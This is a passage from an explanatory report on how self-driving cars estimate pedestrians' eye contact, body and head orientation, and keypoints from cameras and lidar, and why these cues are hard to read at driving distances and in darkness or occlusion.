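These cues also vary by place, and the street recordings come from few places. PIE covers one city, and 276 of JAAD's 346 clips come from Kremenchuk in Ukraine. The side people check first depends on which side of the road cars use. In the German treadmill study, most participants looked left first, but a few consistently looked right. Rasouli and colleagues note that weather matters too, because hoods and umbrellas hide people's faces and make it harder to tell whether they are paying attention.

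### Do drivers and pedestrians really make eye contact?

Road safety advice often tells pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers, and many people believe they do. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019), 66% of the 357 people surveyed said they try to make eye contact at a crosswalk without traffic lights. To test whether this is possible, the researchers photographed a car in nine kinds of light at distances from 5 to 30 m, and asked half the participants where the driver was looking. Participants said they couldn't see in 91% of answers at 15 m, and in 60% even at 5 m.

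At 40 km/h, a car 15 m away arrives in 1.3 s. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that pedestrians have nearly always decided whether to cross by then, and that they base the decision on the car's motion. The test reduced, from 79% to 53%, the share of participants who believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to make eye contact.

Observations of street traffic support this. *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, based on video of busy traffic, found that eye contact played no major role and that there were almost no gestures. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) watched 701 encounters at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Drivers rarely honked or flashed their lights, and neither side often used hand gestures. Pedestrians questioned afterwards were more likely to have relied on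 what the vehicle did than on signals from the driver, with some cultural differences.

Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, dispute the idea that eye contact is unnecessary. They asked 1,835 people to watch simulated videos of an approaching car and hold down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. People held the key 50% of the time when the driver made eye contact and 31% when the driver didn't. The car's motion had a larger effect than eye contact.

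The two experiments' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because each set-up made its own result more likely. Onkhar and colleagues made the driver easy to see by using a car that approached at 13 km/h and a camera view narrow enough to look zoomed in. AlAdawy and colleagues had people view still photographs on their own screens, which may show less than a person at the kerb would see. The experiments also measured different things, and eye contact can make people feel safer without changing what they do. In one earlier study that Onkhar and colleagues describe, 65 people felt safer in front of a driver who made eye contact than in front of one reading a newspaper, but they did not start to cross at significantly different times.

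Researchers had mostly assumed eye contact without measuring it, according to *Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact*, which used eye trackers on both the driver and the pedestrian. *From sight to insight*, a Delft thesis, defines eye contact as two people looking within 4° of each other. At 15 m, 4° is about a metre, so the definition can include a pedestrian who is looking at the bonnet. Two people can also meet the definition without either of them noticing.

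A pedestrian's look at the car can help predict a crossing even if they never see the driver's eyes, because it is a sign that they are checking the traffic. It may also be a signal to the driver. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment in which more drivers stopped when a pedestrian looked them in the eye than when the pedestrian looked above their heads. A driverless car can't make eye contact, but it can respond by slowing early enough for the pedestrian to notice.

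## How does a car work out which way a person is facing and how they are standing?

In the studies described so far, annotators judged from video where pedestrians were looking, or headsets and motion sensors measured it. A car's software has to work out the same things from camera images and lidar points. Depending on the method, it estimates one angle for the whole body, the positions of the joints, the direction of the head, or whether the person is looking at the car.

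A single angle isn't enough to describe which way a person is facing if, for example, they are at the kerb with their chest pointing along the pavement and their head turned towards the road.

### One angle for the whole body

The detector already estimates a heading for each 3D box, but this is unreliable for pedestrians. Software can also crop the person out of the camera image and pass the crop to a network that estimates which way the body is facing. Either way, a network has to output an angle, and angles wrap around at 360°, so ordinary subtraction treats 359° and 1° as 358° apart when they differ by only 2°.

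Headings of 350° and 10° are only 20° apart, with 0° halfway between them, but averaging the two numbers gives 180°, the opposite direction. A tracker that averaged headings this way would show a pedestrian facing the wrong way whenever their heading passed 0°.

Training has the same problem. A network learns by adjusting itself to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. If the true direction is 0°, outputs of 1° and 359° are equally good, but if the loss is the squared difference, it is 1 for the first and 128,881 for the second. Prokudin, Gehler and Nowozin (2018), in *Deep Directional Statistics*, point out that wrapping the numbers round at 360° is not a simple fix, because the loss then has a sudden jump that makes training harder.

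One solution is to replace the angle φ with the pair (cos φ, sin φ), which gives the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. Networks that output this pair are called biternion networks. The average now comes out correctly:

1. 350° becomes (0.985, −0.174), and 10° becomes (0.985, 0.174).
2. The average of the two pairs is (0.985, 0).
3. That point lies in the direction 0°.

The matching loss is 1 − cos(error), which rises smoothly from 0.00015 for an error of 1° in either direction to 1 at 90° and 2 at 180°.

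A single sine and cosine pair can't express that someone is facing either left or right. In a blurred image of a person seen side-on, both may be plausible, but averaging the pairs for 90° and 270° gives (0, 0), which has no direction. Dividing the circle into bins and scoring each one solves this, because the left and right bins can both score highly. *Fine-Grained Head Pose Estimation Without Keypoints* (2017) used bins to find the rough direction of a head and a second loss to refine it. Prokudin and colleagues had their network output several bell curves on the circle instead, each with a centre, a width and a weight, so it can give two possible directions and a confidence for each.

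Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) estimated body orientation from camera images in *MEBOW* by sorting it into bins. They defined it using two lines, one from the right shoulder to the left and one from the midpoint of the shoulders to the midpoint of the hips. The chest faces at right angles to both lines, and body orientation is that direction seen from above. Annotators recorded it in steps of 5° for about 133,000 people in everyday photographs.

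The network scores 72 bins, each covering 5° of orientation. Training converged when the target was a bell curve centred on the correct bin, which penalises small errors less than large ones. It did not converge with an ordinary classification loss, which penalises every wrong bin equally. The curve wraps round the circle because the distance between bins i and j is the smaller of |i − j| and 72 − |i − j|, which makes bins 0 and 71 neighbours.

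Wu and colleagues compared their dataset with TUD, an older collection of about 5,000 outdoor images of pedestrians. They gave the network the correct box around each person.

| Trained on | Tested on | Average error | Within 22.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEBOW | MEBOW | 8.4° | 94% |
| MEBOW | TUD | 14.3° | 77% |
| TUD | TUD | 8.4° | 95% |
| TUD | MEBOW | 32.2° | 50% |

The second row is the best guide to how the network might perform in a car, because it gives the error on street images from a source the network wasn't trained on. An error of 14° is small enough to tell whether someone's chest points across the road or along the pavement, which are 90° apart, but too large to show reliably from one image that they have begun to turn. An average can also hide a few very large errors, such as mistaking a person's back for their front.

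The network estimates how the person is turned relative to the camera's line of sight, so the car then has to work out which way they are facing relative to its own direction of travel. If a pedestrian stands 30° to the right of the car's direction of travel and appears exactly side-on, facing left, they are facing 60° to the left of that direction, not straight across the road.

### Joints in the camera image

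Keypoints show whether someone is leaning forward or has lifted a foot, which an angle doesn't. A common set has 17 keypoints: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. For each one, a typical network produces a heatmap that scores how likely each part of the image is to contain that keypoint. The highest score marks the estimated position.

When several people are in view, the software also has to work out which joints belong to which person. Top-down methods detect each person first, crop the image around them and look for one skeleton in the crop. *LPFormer* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the dominant approach for images. Bottom-up methods find all the joints in the image and then group them into people.

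A top-down method enlarges each detected person's crop to a standard size, which helps with small figures, but it can't recover a skeleton for anyone the detector missed. If two people overlap, one crop contains joints from both. A bottom-up method doesn't depend on a person detector, and its running time depends less on how many people are in view, but it can attach one person's arm to another.

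Waymo researchers tested a top-down network on 42,199 pedestrians from the company's own recordings. It scored 78% on a measure of keypoint accuracy that allows for the size of the person in the image, and 83% when the system also used lidar (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-modal 3D Human Pose Estimation with 2D Weak Supervision in Autonomous Driving*).

Keypoints in a flat image only partly determine which way someone is facing. The shoulders look widest when a person faces the camera or directly away from it, and the order of the left and right shoulders distinguishes the two. But if the shoulders are 35 cm apart, turning 20° from the camera only reduces their apparent width to 33 cm, and the width is the same whether the person turns left or right. The nose and ears can show which way the person has turned if the head and chest point the same way, but those of the person at the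 kerb do not.

A network can learn to convert 2D joint positions into an angle. Monoloco++ does this, and *Human Orientation Estimation under Partial Observation* (2024) compares it with Wu and colleagues' network on partly visible people. Another approach is to infer a 3D skeleton from the photograph and calculate the chest direction from it. When Wu and colleagues tried this with a network whose 3D training data came from an indoor studio, the average error was 26.2°. Adding 2D joint labels from everyday photographs reduced it to 13.9°, and adding orientation labels as well reduced it to 11.0°. Estimating the angle directly was still more accurate, with an average error of 8.4°.

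### Joints in three dimensions

Lidar supplies the depth that a single image lacks, but its points lie on a person's clothes and skin. The joints are inside the body, so no lidar point marks the elbow itself. A network has to learn where the joints are, and labelling them by hand in a sparse cloud of points is slow and expensive.

Zheng and colleagues avoided most of that work by creating 3D labels from 2D ones:

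1. An annotator marks the elbow in the camera image.
2. The software calculates where each lidar point falls in the same image, which it can do because it knows how the two sensors are aligned.
3. It averages the 3D positions of the points near the mark. A point at distance d from the mark gets a weight proportional to exp(−T × d²), where T sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. The average becomes the elbow's 3D label. If no lidar point is close to the mark, the label counts for less in training.

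The method assumes that depth changes little around each joint. This is presumably least true where an arm crosses in front of the body, because some points near the wrist will be on the chest behind it. The labels also lie on the surface of the body, a few centimetres closer to the car than the joints.

The researchers trained their system on 155,182 pedestrians with 2D labels and tested it on 986 with hand-made 3D labels. The system first produces heatmaps from the camera image and attaches their scores to the lidar points. A second network then estimates 13 keypoints from up to 256 lidar points per person. The average joint error was 13.9 cm when the camera network located the joints and lidar only added depth afterwards, 10.8 cm with lidar alone, and 10.3 cm with both. Adding the camera to lidar helped most with the wrists, cutting the error from 16.5 to 13.2 cm, but it slightly increased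 the error for the hips.

Waymo later published a small set of 3D joint labels and a much larger set of 2D ones. *HUM3DIL* (Zanfir, Zanfir and colleagues, 2022) trains a single network on both. When a person has 3D labels, the loss is the distance between the estimated and true joints. When they have only 2D labels, the estimated 3D joints are projected into the image, and the loss is their distance from the labels there. A 2D label can't correct an error along the camera's line of sight, but the lidar points help with that. Without the 2D loss, the average error rose from 6.7 to 8.6 cm.

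Ye and colleagues used lidar data without images. Their software finds each person, draws a box around them and estimates 14 keypoints from the lidar points inside the box. When they first estimated the keypoints from the features that the detector uses to draw boxes, the error was 18 cm. These features describe the scene from above and lose much of the information about height. Adding a second network that uses the individual points cut the error to 6.2 cm. So a system built to draw accurate boxes may discard much of the information about a person's posture before later modules can use it.

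In *3D Human Keypoints Estimation from Point Clouds in the Wild*, Weng, Gorban and colleagues (2023) trained a network to locate body keypoints without any human labels. They started with simulated lidar scans of computer-generated bodies, then refined the network on about 200,000 unlabelled samples from real streets, using facts about body shape and movement. For example, a point on a forearm should stay in the same place relative to the forearm from one frame to the next, and the points around a limb should be roughly symmetrical about it.

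| Method | Sensors | Human labels used in training | Average joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Camera and lidar | 2D only | 10.3 cm |
| Zanfir and colleagues | Camera and lidar | Many 2D, few 3D | 6.7 cm |
| Ye and colleagues | Lidar | 3D only | 6.2 cm |
| Weng and colleagues | Lidar | None | 13.9 cm |
| Weng and colleagues, after further training | Lidar | 3D only | 10.1 cm |

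The tests used different samples of Waymo's data, so small differences between rows mean little. The 13.9 cm error was also measured more leniently than the others, because the researchers matched each estimated joint to whichever labelled joint gave the best overall fit. A skeleton with left and right swapped would score well despite facing the wrong way. The unlabelled data mainly reduced the number of labels the network needed. With a tenth of the 3D labels, its error was 13.4 cm, compared with 16.4 cm for the same kind of network trained from scratch.

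The errors also cover only the joints that a method found and matched to a label. A second score in Waymo's benchmark adds a 25 cm penalty for each unmatched joint. On the official test set, Ye and colleagues' method had an average error of 5.9 cm but a penalised score of 15.2 cm. If both figures use the same matched joints, almost half of the joints in the penalised score were missing or surplus.

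A method with an error of about 6 cm on the joints it finds gives a useful body orientation. Ye and colleagues' error for the shoulders was 4.6 cm. If one shoulder is 5 cm too far forward and the other is correct, the line between them turns by about 8°, roughly Wu and colleagues' error on photographs. Ye and colleagues' largest error was 9.5 cm, for the wrists, which matters more for reading gestures than for judging facing direction.

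### Whole-body models

Some estimators recover the surface of the body as well as its joints. They start with a standard digital body, and a network estimates how far each joint is rotated and how the person's build differs from the standard. The rotation of the whole body directly gives the direction the person is facing. The result is nearly always anatomically possible, whereas a network that estimates each joint separately can give someone arms of different lengths. But the software may have guessed the position of a limb it could not see, and a planner would need to know which limbs were guessed.

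Recent estimators work from ordinary video, and researchers already use them as measuring tools. For example, *Anchor the Man, Move the Camera* (2026), a study of computer-generated video, uses an estimator called GVHMR to classify people as facing the front, side or back, and a newer one, SAM 3D Body, as an additional check.

*Direct Clinical Joint Angle Extraction from Parametric Body Model Rotation Matrices* (2026) tested a whole-body estimator called GEM-X on people who walked, squatted or stood up from a chair in front of one smartphone. Across 15 joint angles, such as the bend of the knee, the average error was 4.5°, or 3.1° after the researchers removed the constant offset in each recording. A pedestrian in traffic is usually farther from the camera than these people were, and often partly hidden. The joint angle errors also don't measure how accurately GEM-X estimates which way the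 whole person is facing. Zanfir and colleagues chose keypoints for Waymo in 2022 partly because whole-body methods were slow.

### The direction of the head

Torso direction is a poor substitute for head direction. In Li and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment with shuttles, people turned their eyes, head and body when a shuttle approached from behind and to the side. When it approached at right angles, as a car does for someone facing the road, they relied more on their head and eyes.

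A head's direction has three angles: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (nodding) and roll (tilting). Yaw matters most for traffic, and it is most affected by the jump at 360° because a car's camera often records the backs of people's heads. Many earlier systems only had to handle faces turned roughly towards the camera. *WHENet* (2020) extended the range by measuring yaw errors the short way round the circle.

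Two very different sets of the three angles can also describe nearly the same head orientation. Cao, Chu and colleagues (2020), in *A Vector-based Representation to Enhance Head Pose Estimation*, found this to be a particular problem in profile views. Their network instead outputs three arrows fixed to the head at right angles to one another. *Towards Robust and Unconstrained Full Range of Rotation Head Pose Estimation* (2023) trained a network with a loss based on the smallest single rotation that would turn the estimated head orientation into the true one, and this loss performed significantly better than squared error.

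Image quality makes a larger difference than the choice of encoding. Prokudin and colleagues measured an average yaw error of about 6° for people in a meeting room, where the camera and lighting stayed the same, and about 23° for pedestrians in low-resolution surveillance video. Letting the network give several possible directions didn't reduce the 23° error, although its probabilities fitted the true directions slightly better.

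*Lightweight Pedestrian Head-Orientation Recognition Network for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction* (Li, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) describes a simpler approach, a classifier that sorts head orientation into eight directions of 45° each. The network takes a crop of the head, resized to 50 × 50 pixels, and has only five convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns). It chose the correct direction for 97.35% of test images, practically the same as the 97.23% achieved by VGG-16, a much larger network from 2014, after training on the same images. Most errors were between neighbouring directions.

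The 97% figure is probably too optimistic for a car. The images came from four older datasets, including airport surveillance and people talking during a coffee break, and the researchers removed any that were too poor to label reliably, whereas a car also has to deal with pedestrians who are hard to make out. When the head was unclear, the annotators used the upper body as a clue, so those labels may be least reliable when the head and body point in different directions. Even a correct answer can be up to 22.5° off, because each class is 45° wide.

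The researchers applied the classifier to dashcam images from JAAD and PIE. They show seven examples for each direction, all of which they consider correct, but they give no accuracy for either dataset. The classifier's accuracy on a car's own footage is therefore still unknown.

### Whether the person is looking at the car

Eye direction is harder to estimate than head direction, because a pupil covers very few pixels. Most road research uses a simpler task, which is to decide whether a person is looking towards the camera. *Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* introduced the LOOK dataset for this task in 2021. It covers 7,944 pedestrians in Boston, Singapore, Tübingen and Palo Alto. Four people labelled each pedestrian, and the researchers kept only the labels on which at least three agreed.

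In their detector, a bottom-up program finds the 17 keypoints, and a small network uses their positions, rather than the image of the face, to decide whether the person is looking. The researchers compared this detector with networks that use image crops. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks people who are looking above people who aren't. A perfect score is 100, and guessing would get about 50 because the tests used equal numbers of both groups.

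| Trained on | Tested on | Best network using image crops | Network using keypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | JAAD | 79.7 | 85.9 |
| JAAD | LOOK | 83.4 | 92.5 |
| LOOK | JAAD | 73.7 | 86.0 |

Keypoints did better than image crops in every test, and their lead was larger when the training and test data came from different places. This is probably because a crop includes the background, lighting and clothing from one set of videos, which a network can learn to rely on, while keypoints leave these out. Adding image crops to the keypoints made the results worse.

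The detector seems mostly to measure which way the head is facing. It scored 86.3 on JAAD using only the five keypoints on the head, and 76.4 using only those on the rest of the body. A network that used crops of the eyes scored 77.4. The detector would probably classify someone who faces the car but glances elsewhere as looking at the car.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on an ordinary street than these scores suggest. Only 9% of the labelled pedestrian images in PIE show someone looking at the camera. Suppose a detector identifies 86% of the people who are looking and wrongly flags 14% of the others. If equal numbers of people were looking and not looking, 86% of those it flagged would really be looking, but with PIE's proportions the figure falls to 38%.

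The Honda Research Institute returned to the question in March 2026 with RAID, a dataset of driving scenes from the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding*, Agarwal, Chen and Dariush (2026) drew boxes around the bodies and faces of pedestrians in 695 scenes and labelled each person as looking, not looking or not sure. They left out the "not sure" cases and trained the same kind of network on the body crops and on the face crops.

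| Task | Average precision for "looking" | Average precision for "not looking" |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a given body crop | 46 | 78 |
| Classify a given face crop | 75 | 92 |
| Find the face and classify it | 70 | 36 |

Face crops were much better than body crops when annotators supplied the boxes. When software had to find the face first, as it does in a car, the score for people who weren't looking fell from 92 to 36. The researchers think this is because faces turned away are harder to detect. Those are the people a car most needs to identify as unaware of it. RAID has no keypoint detector for comparison, so it doesn't show whether faces or keypoints work better.

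Agarwal and colleagues also combine the "looking" score with an estimate of how much each person affects the driver. They average the estimate with one minus the score, so a pedestrian who looks at the car counts as less of a risk. They give examples but don't measure whether this improves the car's decisions. In the Toronto recordings, people whose heads were turned to the road were more likely to cross, and a planner that used looking only to lower the risk would miss that.

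## Why are these cues hard to see at driving distances?

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 37 m to stop comfortably. If a person at the kerb is 40 m away, the car has to detect their posture and head direction almost immediately. At that distance, the person's head covers only a few pixels of the camera image and may return a single lidar point.

### Pixels and laser points on a person 40 metres away

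A camera spreads a fixed number of pixels over its field of view. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60°, each degree gets 32 pixels on average. For a head 16 cm wide, the calculation goes like this:

1. At a distance of d metres, the head spans 0.16 / d radians, or about 9.2 / d degrees.
2. At 10 m that is 0.92°, or 29 pixels.
3. At 40 m it is 0.23°, or 7 pixels.

A 120° lens spreads the same pixels over twice the angle, leaving fewer than 4 pixels across the head at 40 m. Lenses that keep straight lines straight put fewer pixels per degree in the middle of the image than at its edges, so a person nearly straight ahead covers fewer pixels than these averages imply.

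Lidar points also get sparser with distance. If the beams are 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically, the points on a person 40 m away are 14 cm apart across the body and 28 cm apart from top to bottom. An adult 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide returns about six rows of three or four points. A head 16 cm wide and 24 cm tall returns about one point, which shows where the head is but not which way it faces.

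The table also includes two sharper sensors. A 17-megapixel camera like Waymo's newest could have a resolution of 5,000 by 3,400 pixels, and is assumed to cover 60°. The finer lidar has beams 0.1° apart horizontally and vertically, roughly what current high-resolution car lidars achieve.

| | 10 m | 25 m | 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head width, 1,920 pixels across 60° | 29 px | 12 px | 7 px |
| Head width, 1,920 pixels across 120° | 15 px | 6 px | 3.7 px |
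| Head width, 5,000 pixels across 60° | 76 px | 31 px | 19 px |
| Lidar points on an adult, beams 0.2° × 0.4° | 350 | 56 | 22 |
| Lidar points on the head, same lidar | 16 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Lidar points on an adult, beams 0.1° × 0.1° | 2,800 | 450 | 170 |
| Lidar points on the head, same lidar | 130 | 20 | 8 |

A head seven pixels wide can be detected, but a turn of that head is barely visible. The tip of the nose is about 10 cm from the centre of the head, so a 20° turn moves it 3.4 cm sideways. In the 1,920-pixel image, that is 6 pixels at 10 m and 1.6 pixels at 40 m. The 17-megapixel camera would record 4 pixels at 40 m. The iris is about 12 mm across, so at 40 m it covers half a pixel in the 1,920-pixel image and 1.4 pixels with the 17-megapixel camera. A sharper camera can therefore make head direction readable at this distance, but probably not gaze.

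Larger body parts can be located with fewer pixels than smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues gave their keypoint system camera crops of three sizes, from 48 × 48 to 256 × 256 pixels. The average joint error stayed at about 10.3 cm, but the wrist error fell from 15.0 to 13.2 cm with the largest crop. The system also used a deeper network with that crop, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Keypoints only up to 25 metres

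Waymo's *Pose Estimation*, a public challenge for finding 3D keypoints, covers the joints of pedestrians and cyclists only up to 25 m from the car. At 50 km/h a car covers 25 m in 1.8 s. A firm stop on a dry road takes 21 m, so the software would have 0.3 s to notice a posture and act on it. A comfortable stop would have had to start 12 m earlier. At 30 km/h the limit matters much less, because a comfortable stop takes 15 m, which leaves more than a second to notice and act.

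Because of this limit, the benchmark's public scores for 3D keypoints cover people at close range, though Waymo's own cars may estimate posture from farther away. Waymo's *3D Detection*, the matching benchmark for bounding boxes, has a separate distance band for objects beyond 50 m.

One likely reason for the limit is that joints are hard to label. No lidar point marks the joint, and at 40 m there may be no point on the arm. Zheng and colleagues had several annotators mark each joint and combined their answers. They ended up with about 200 people labelled in 2D for every one in 3D. They also considered data from games, virtual reality and animation a poor substitute, because the depth sensors used for it are denser and mostly work at short range indoors. Annotators marked only the joints they could see, so labels are scarcest for distant and partly hidden people, for whom a network most needs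 examples.

Head direction is hard to estimate even at ranges where people can label joints. Zheng and colleagues' best system had an average error of about 8 cm for the nose and 9 cm for the shoulders. If the shoulders are 35 cm apart, a 9 cm error in one of them can turn the estimated chest direction by 14°. The nose is only 10 cm from the centre of the head, so an 8 cm error in its position can turn the estimated head direction by almost 40°.

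### Parked cars, crowds and darkness

A parked car hides a person's legs first. Suppose a camera 2 m above the road looks over the roof of a parked car 1.5 m tall and 18 m away, and a person stands 2 m behind the car. The camera can see only the part of the person more than 1.44 m above the ground. An adult's head is visible, but not the hips, knees and feet that would show the first step. A child 1.15 m tall is completely hidden.

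A parked van can hide an adult until it is too late to stop. Suppose the car's roof sensors will pass 2 m to the side of the van, and someone is waiting 1 m beyond its far end, set back half a metre from its road-facing side. The sensors have no clear view of that person until the car is 5 m away. An emergency stop from 30 km/h takes 9 m, so no method of reading posture would help. The car can only protect the person by slowing down before it can see anyone.

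Lidar also returns fewer points from a pedestrian who is partly hidden. If something covers three quarters of an adult at 40 m, about five of the 22 points remain. Points from a wall, a bush or another person a few centimetres away can look like part of the body. Zheng, Shi and colleagues found that camera images helped a great deal in such cases, especially in telling limbs apart (*Supplementary Material for Multi-Modal 3D Human Pose Estimation with 2D Weak Supervision*). Waymo's detection scores understate the problem because they ignore any labelled person who returned no lidar points.

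At night a camera needs a longer exposure, and movement during the exposure blurs the image. A car that takes a corner of 15 m radius at 20 km/h turns about 21° a second. In a 20-millisecond exposure it turns 0.42°, which blurs the 1,920-pixel image by 13 pixels, nearly twice the width of a head at 40 m. With a 1-millisecond daylight exposure, the blur is less than a pixel.

Lidar provides its own light and has no such exposure, so it makes up for much of the performance a detector loses to blur. *MambaFusion* (2026) combines cameras and lidar. On artificially blurred images, its average precision, a score out of 100 that falls with missed objects and false alarms, dropped only from 74.9 to 73.8. BEVFormer, which uses cameras alone, fell from 41.7 to 19.8. But these scores measure whether a detector finds the person. At night, with one lidar point on the head and a smeared image, a car may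 locate someone to within centimetres but have little information about where they are looking.

### Telling front from back

People have nearly the same outline from the front and from behind. The differences are in the face, the feet and the way the knees bend, and lidar rows 28 cm apart mostly miss them. A detector can therefore get the line of the shoulders right and still conclude that the person is facing the opposite way. At a kerb this is a serious mistake, because it confuses someone facing the road with someone facing away from it.

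Detectors confuse front and back even on cars, whose fronts and backs differ more than pedestrians' do. In *GeoPillars*, Dumbre, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trained seven lidar detectors on simulated cars. All seven had similar heading errors when the researchers ignored front-back reversals, but one detector made these reversals about half as often as a comparable design.

Clothing and luggage make a person's posture harder to see. A long coat, for example, hides the knees. In Zheng and colleagues' examples, backpacks, scooters and bicycles changed the shape of the lidar points so much that a system using lidar alone misplaced joints, especially in the lower body. Adding the camera image corrected much of this, presumably because colour and texture distinguish a bag from the wearer's back.

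### Children, wheelchair users and people in costume

Smaller bodies return fewer lidar points. A child 1.1 m tall and 0.3 m wide returns about 8 points at 40 m with the coarser lidar, compared with 22 for an adult. The child drops to five points at 52 m and the adult at 84 m. Five points is a common cut-off. The detector in *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection* (2026) ignores labelled boxes with fewer than five points during training, which excludes a larger share of distant children than of distant adults.

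Unusual shapes are a separate problem, because a network learns what people look like from its training examples. Someone in a wheelchair sets off without lifting a foot, and often without the lean that comes before a step. An inflatable costume can hide the shoulders and the direction of the head. *MambaFusion* shows how badly rarity and varied shapes can affect a detector, though for vehicles rather than people. Cars made up 31% of the training labels and had an average precision of 90.1, while construction vehicles, which come in many shapes and made up 0.7% of the labels, had 32.8.

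The size of the effect for people is hard to establish. Waymo's benchmark separates its scores by type of road user and by distance, but not by age or build. *TriBand-BEV* (2026) cites studies in which the performance of camera-based detectors varied with pedestrians' orientation, appearance and how much of them was hidden, so some people are harder to detect at all, even before a system tries to judge their posture.

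Simulators can produce unlimited labelled examples, but they tend to leave out the same people. The simulated streets in *nuCarla* (Qiao, Cao and Liu, 2025), built for training detectors, contain 38 adult and 8 child figures, none of them sitting or lying down. Detectors trained in simulation may also fail on real streets. When Dumbre and colleagues tested their seven detectors on real recordings, each kept between 4% and 12% of its accuracy. Simulated data seems to work better as a starting point. Weng and colleagues, for example, trained a keypoint network on simulated data and then refined it on real, unlabelled scans.

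### How large the heading errors are

Detectors tested on the nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, have to work with coarse sensor data. The six cameras cover the full circle with images 1,600 pixels wide, which gives at most 27 pixels per degree on average, or about 6 pixels across a head at 40 m. The lidar has 32 beams spread over roughly 40° vertically, so only about two of them hit an adult at 40 m.

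According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the nuScenes rules count heading error only for objects that the detector found. They also score pedestrians only up to 40 m away, but cars up to 50 m. The table gives the average heading errors that Qiao and colleagues list for BEVFormer, and those for *MambaFusion*, converted from radians.

| | Cameras only (BEVFormer) | Cameras and lidar (*MambaFusion*) |
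|---|---|---|
| Car | 3.8° | 3.2° |
| Pedestrian | 24.8° | 11.2° |
| Motorcycle | 25.1° | 6.0° |
| Bicycle | 27.7° | 12.9° |

Heading errors are three to seven times larger for pedestrians than for cars, even though the pedestrians are probably closer on average. An average error of 11° could mean that the detector is slightly wrong about everyone, or that it reverses the heading of one person in 16 and gets the others exactly right. The second column may also be too favourable, because *MambaFusion* reports an average heading error over all classes of 0.247 radians in one table and 0.449 in another for what appears to be the same test.

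Waymo's dataset gives a second measurement of heading error. Its benchmark reports both plain average precision and a heading-weighted version, which counts a detection in full if the heading is exactly right, half if it is 90° off, and not at all if it is reversed. The percentage drop from the plain score to the weighted one is therefore roughly the average heading error divided by 180°. If the plain score is 80 and the weighted score is 76, the drop is 5%, which implies an average error of about 9°.

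Waymo is holding no formal contests in 2026, but its leaderboards are still open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. On the test set, *STELLAR* (2026), a detector with 483 million parameters, scored 83.1 without heading weighting and 81.8 with it, narrowly beating the 83.0 and 81.6 in *Scene Reconstruction as Mapping Priors for 3D Detection*. Both papers report separate pedestrian and vehicle scores on Waymo's validation recordings. The table uses the harder setting, which includes people with as few as one lidar point, and adds two earlier detectors, PointPillars (2019) and HEDNet (2023). The last two columns apply the calculation above.

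| Detector | Frames used | Pedestrians, plain / weighted | Vehicles, plain / weighted | Implied error, pedestrians | Implied error, vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 1 | 62.8 / 50.3 | 63.6 / 63.1 | 36° | 1° |
| HEDNet | 1 | 77.1 / 72.8 | 73.1 / 72.7 | 10° | 1° |
| HEDNet | 4 | 79.4 / 76.8 | 75.1 / 74.6 | 6° | 1° |
| *STELLAR* | 4 | 81.4 / 78.6 | 77.1 / 76.7 | 6° | 1° |

The best detectors now find pedestrians slightly more reliably than vehicles by this measure, although the benchmark requires a tighter box for vehicles. The heading error for pedestrians has fallen by a factor of six since 2019 but is still several times the error for vehicles. These errors are for the heading of the box, which mostly follows the body and not the head.

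### What better sensors and more frames recover

Much of the loss of detail at long range is due to particular sensors, and better ones reduce it. An image 5,000 pixels wide puts as many pixels on a head at 65 m as a 1,920-pixel image does at 25 m. The finer lidar returns as many points from a person at 71 m as the coarser one does at 25 m. If pixels and points were the only obstacle, these sensors would let a method that works at today's 25 m limit work well beyond the comfortable stopping distance from 50 km/h. But the method would also need labels for people at those distances and a clear view of them.

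Combining sensors also helps most at long range. *MambaFusion* compares nuScenes results by distance and reports that BEVFusion, a detector that uses cameras and lidar, had a higher average precision than its lidar part alone by 1.4 points within 20 m, 4.2 points from 20 to 30 m and 7.3 points beyond 30 m. Larger networks also perform better with the same data. When *STELLAR* grew from 25 million to 483 million parameters, its heading-weighted score for pedestrians rose from 46.2 to 75.1.

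Using several frames is the most direct way to reduce front-back confusion. HEDNet's implied pedestrian error fell from 10° to 6° when it received four frames instead of one. Waymo records about ten frames a second, so four frames span 0.3 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 m. Using more than four frames added little in tests of a smaller version of *STELLAR*, where the pedestrian score rose from 69.2 with two frames to 71.7 with four and 72.3 with eight.

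Some of this improvement probably comes from movement, because people nearly always walk forwards and a few frames show which way they are going. Using several frames would therefore help least with a person standing still. The extra frames still add useful points, but they show no direction of travel, and a bush or parked car that hides the person in one frame usually hides them in the next. Qiao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their simulator, where every pedestrian was moving, BEVFormer's heading error for pedestrians was 9°, compared with 25° on real streets, although they attribute the difference to simpler scenes and a better balance of training examples.

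Newer lidars can also measure speed directly, from the frequency shift that movement causes in the returning light. In *AevaScenes* (2026), this raised the average precision for vehicles 200 to 400 m away, with only 5 to 10 lidar points each, by 26 to 33 points when the detector had one frame and by 6 to 7 points when it had five. But these lidars measure only speed towards or away from the sensor, and someone stepping off a kerb moves mostly across the beam. If a pedestrian 40 m ahead and 3 m to the side of the car's path walks straight across at 1.4 m/s, the lidar measures about 0.1 m/s.

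## Why are they hard to read in real time?

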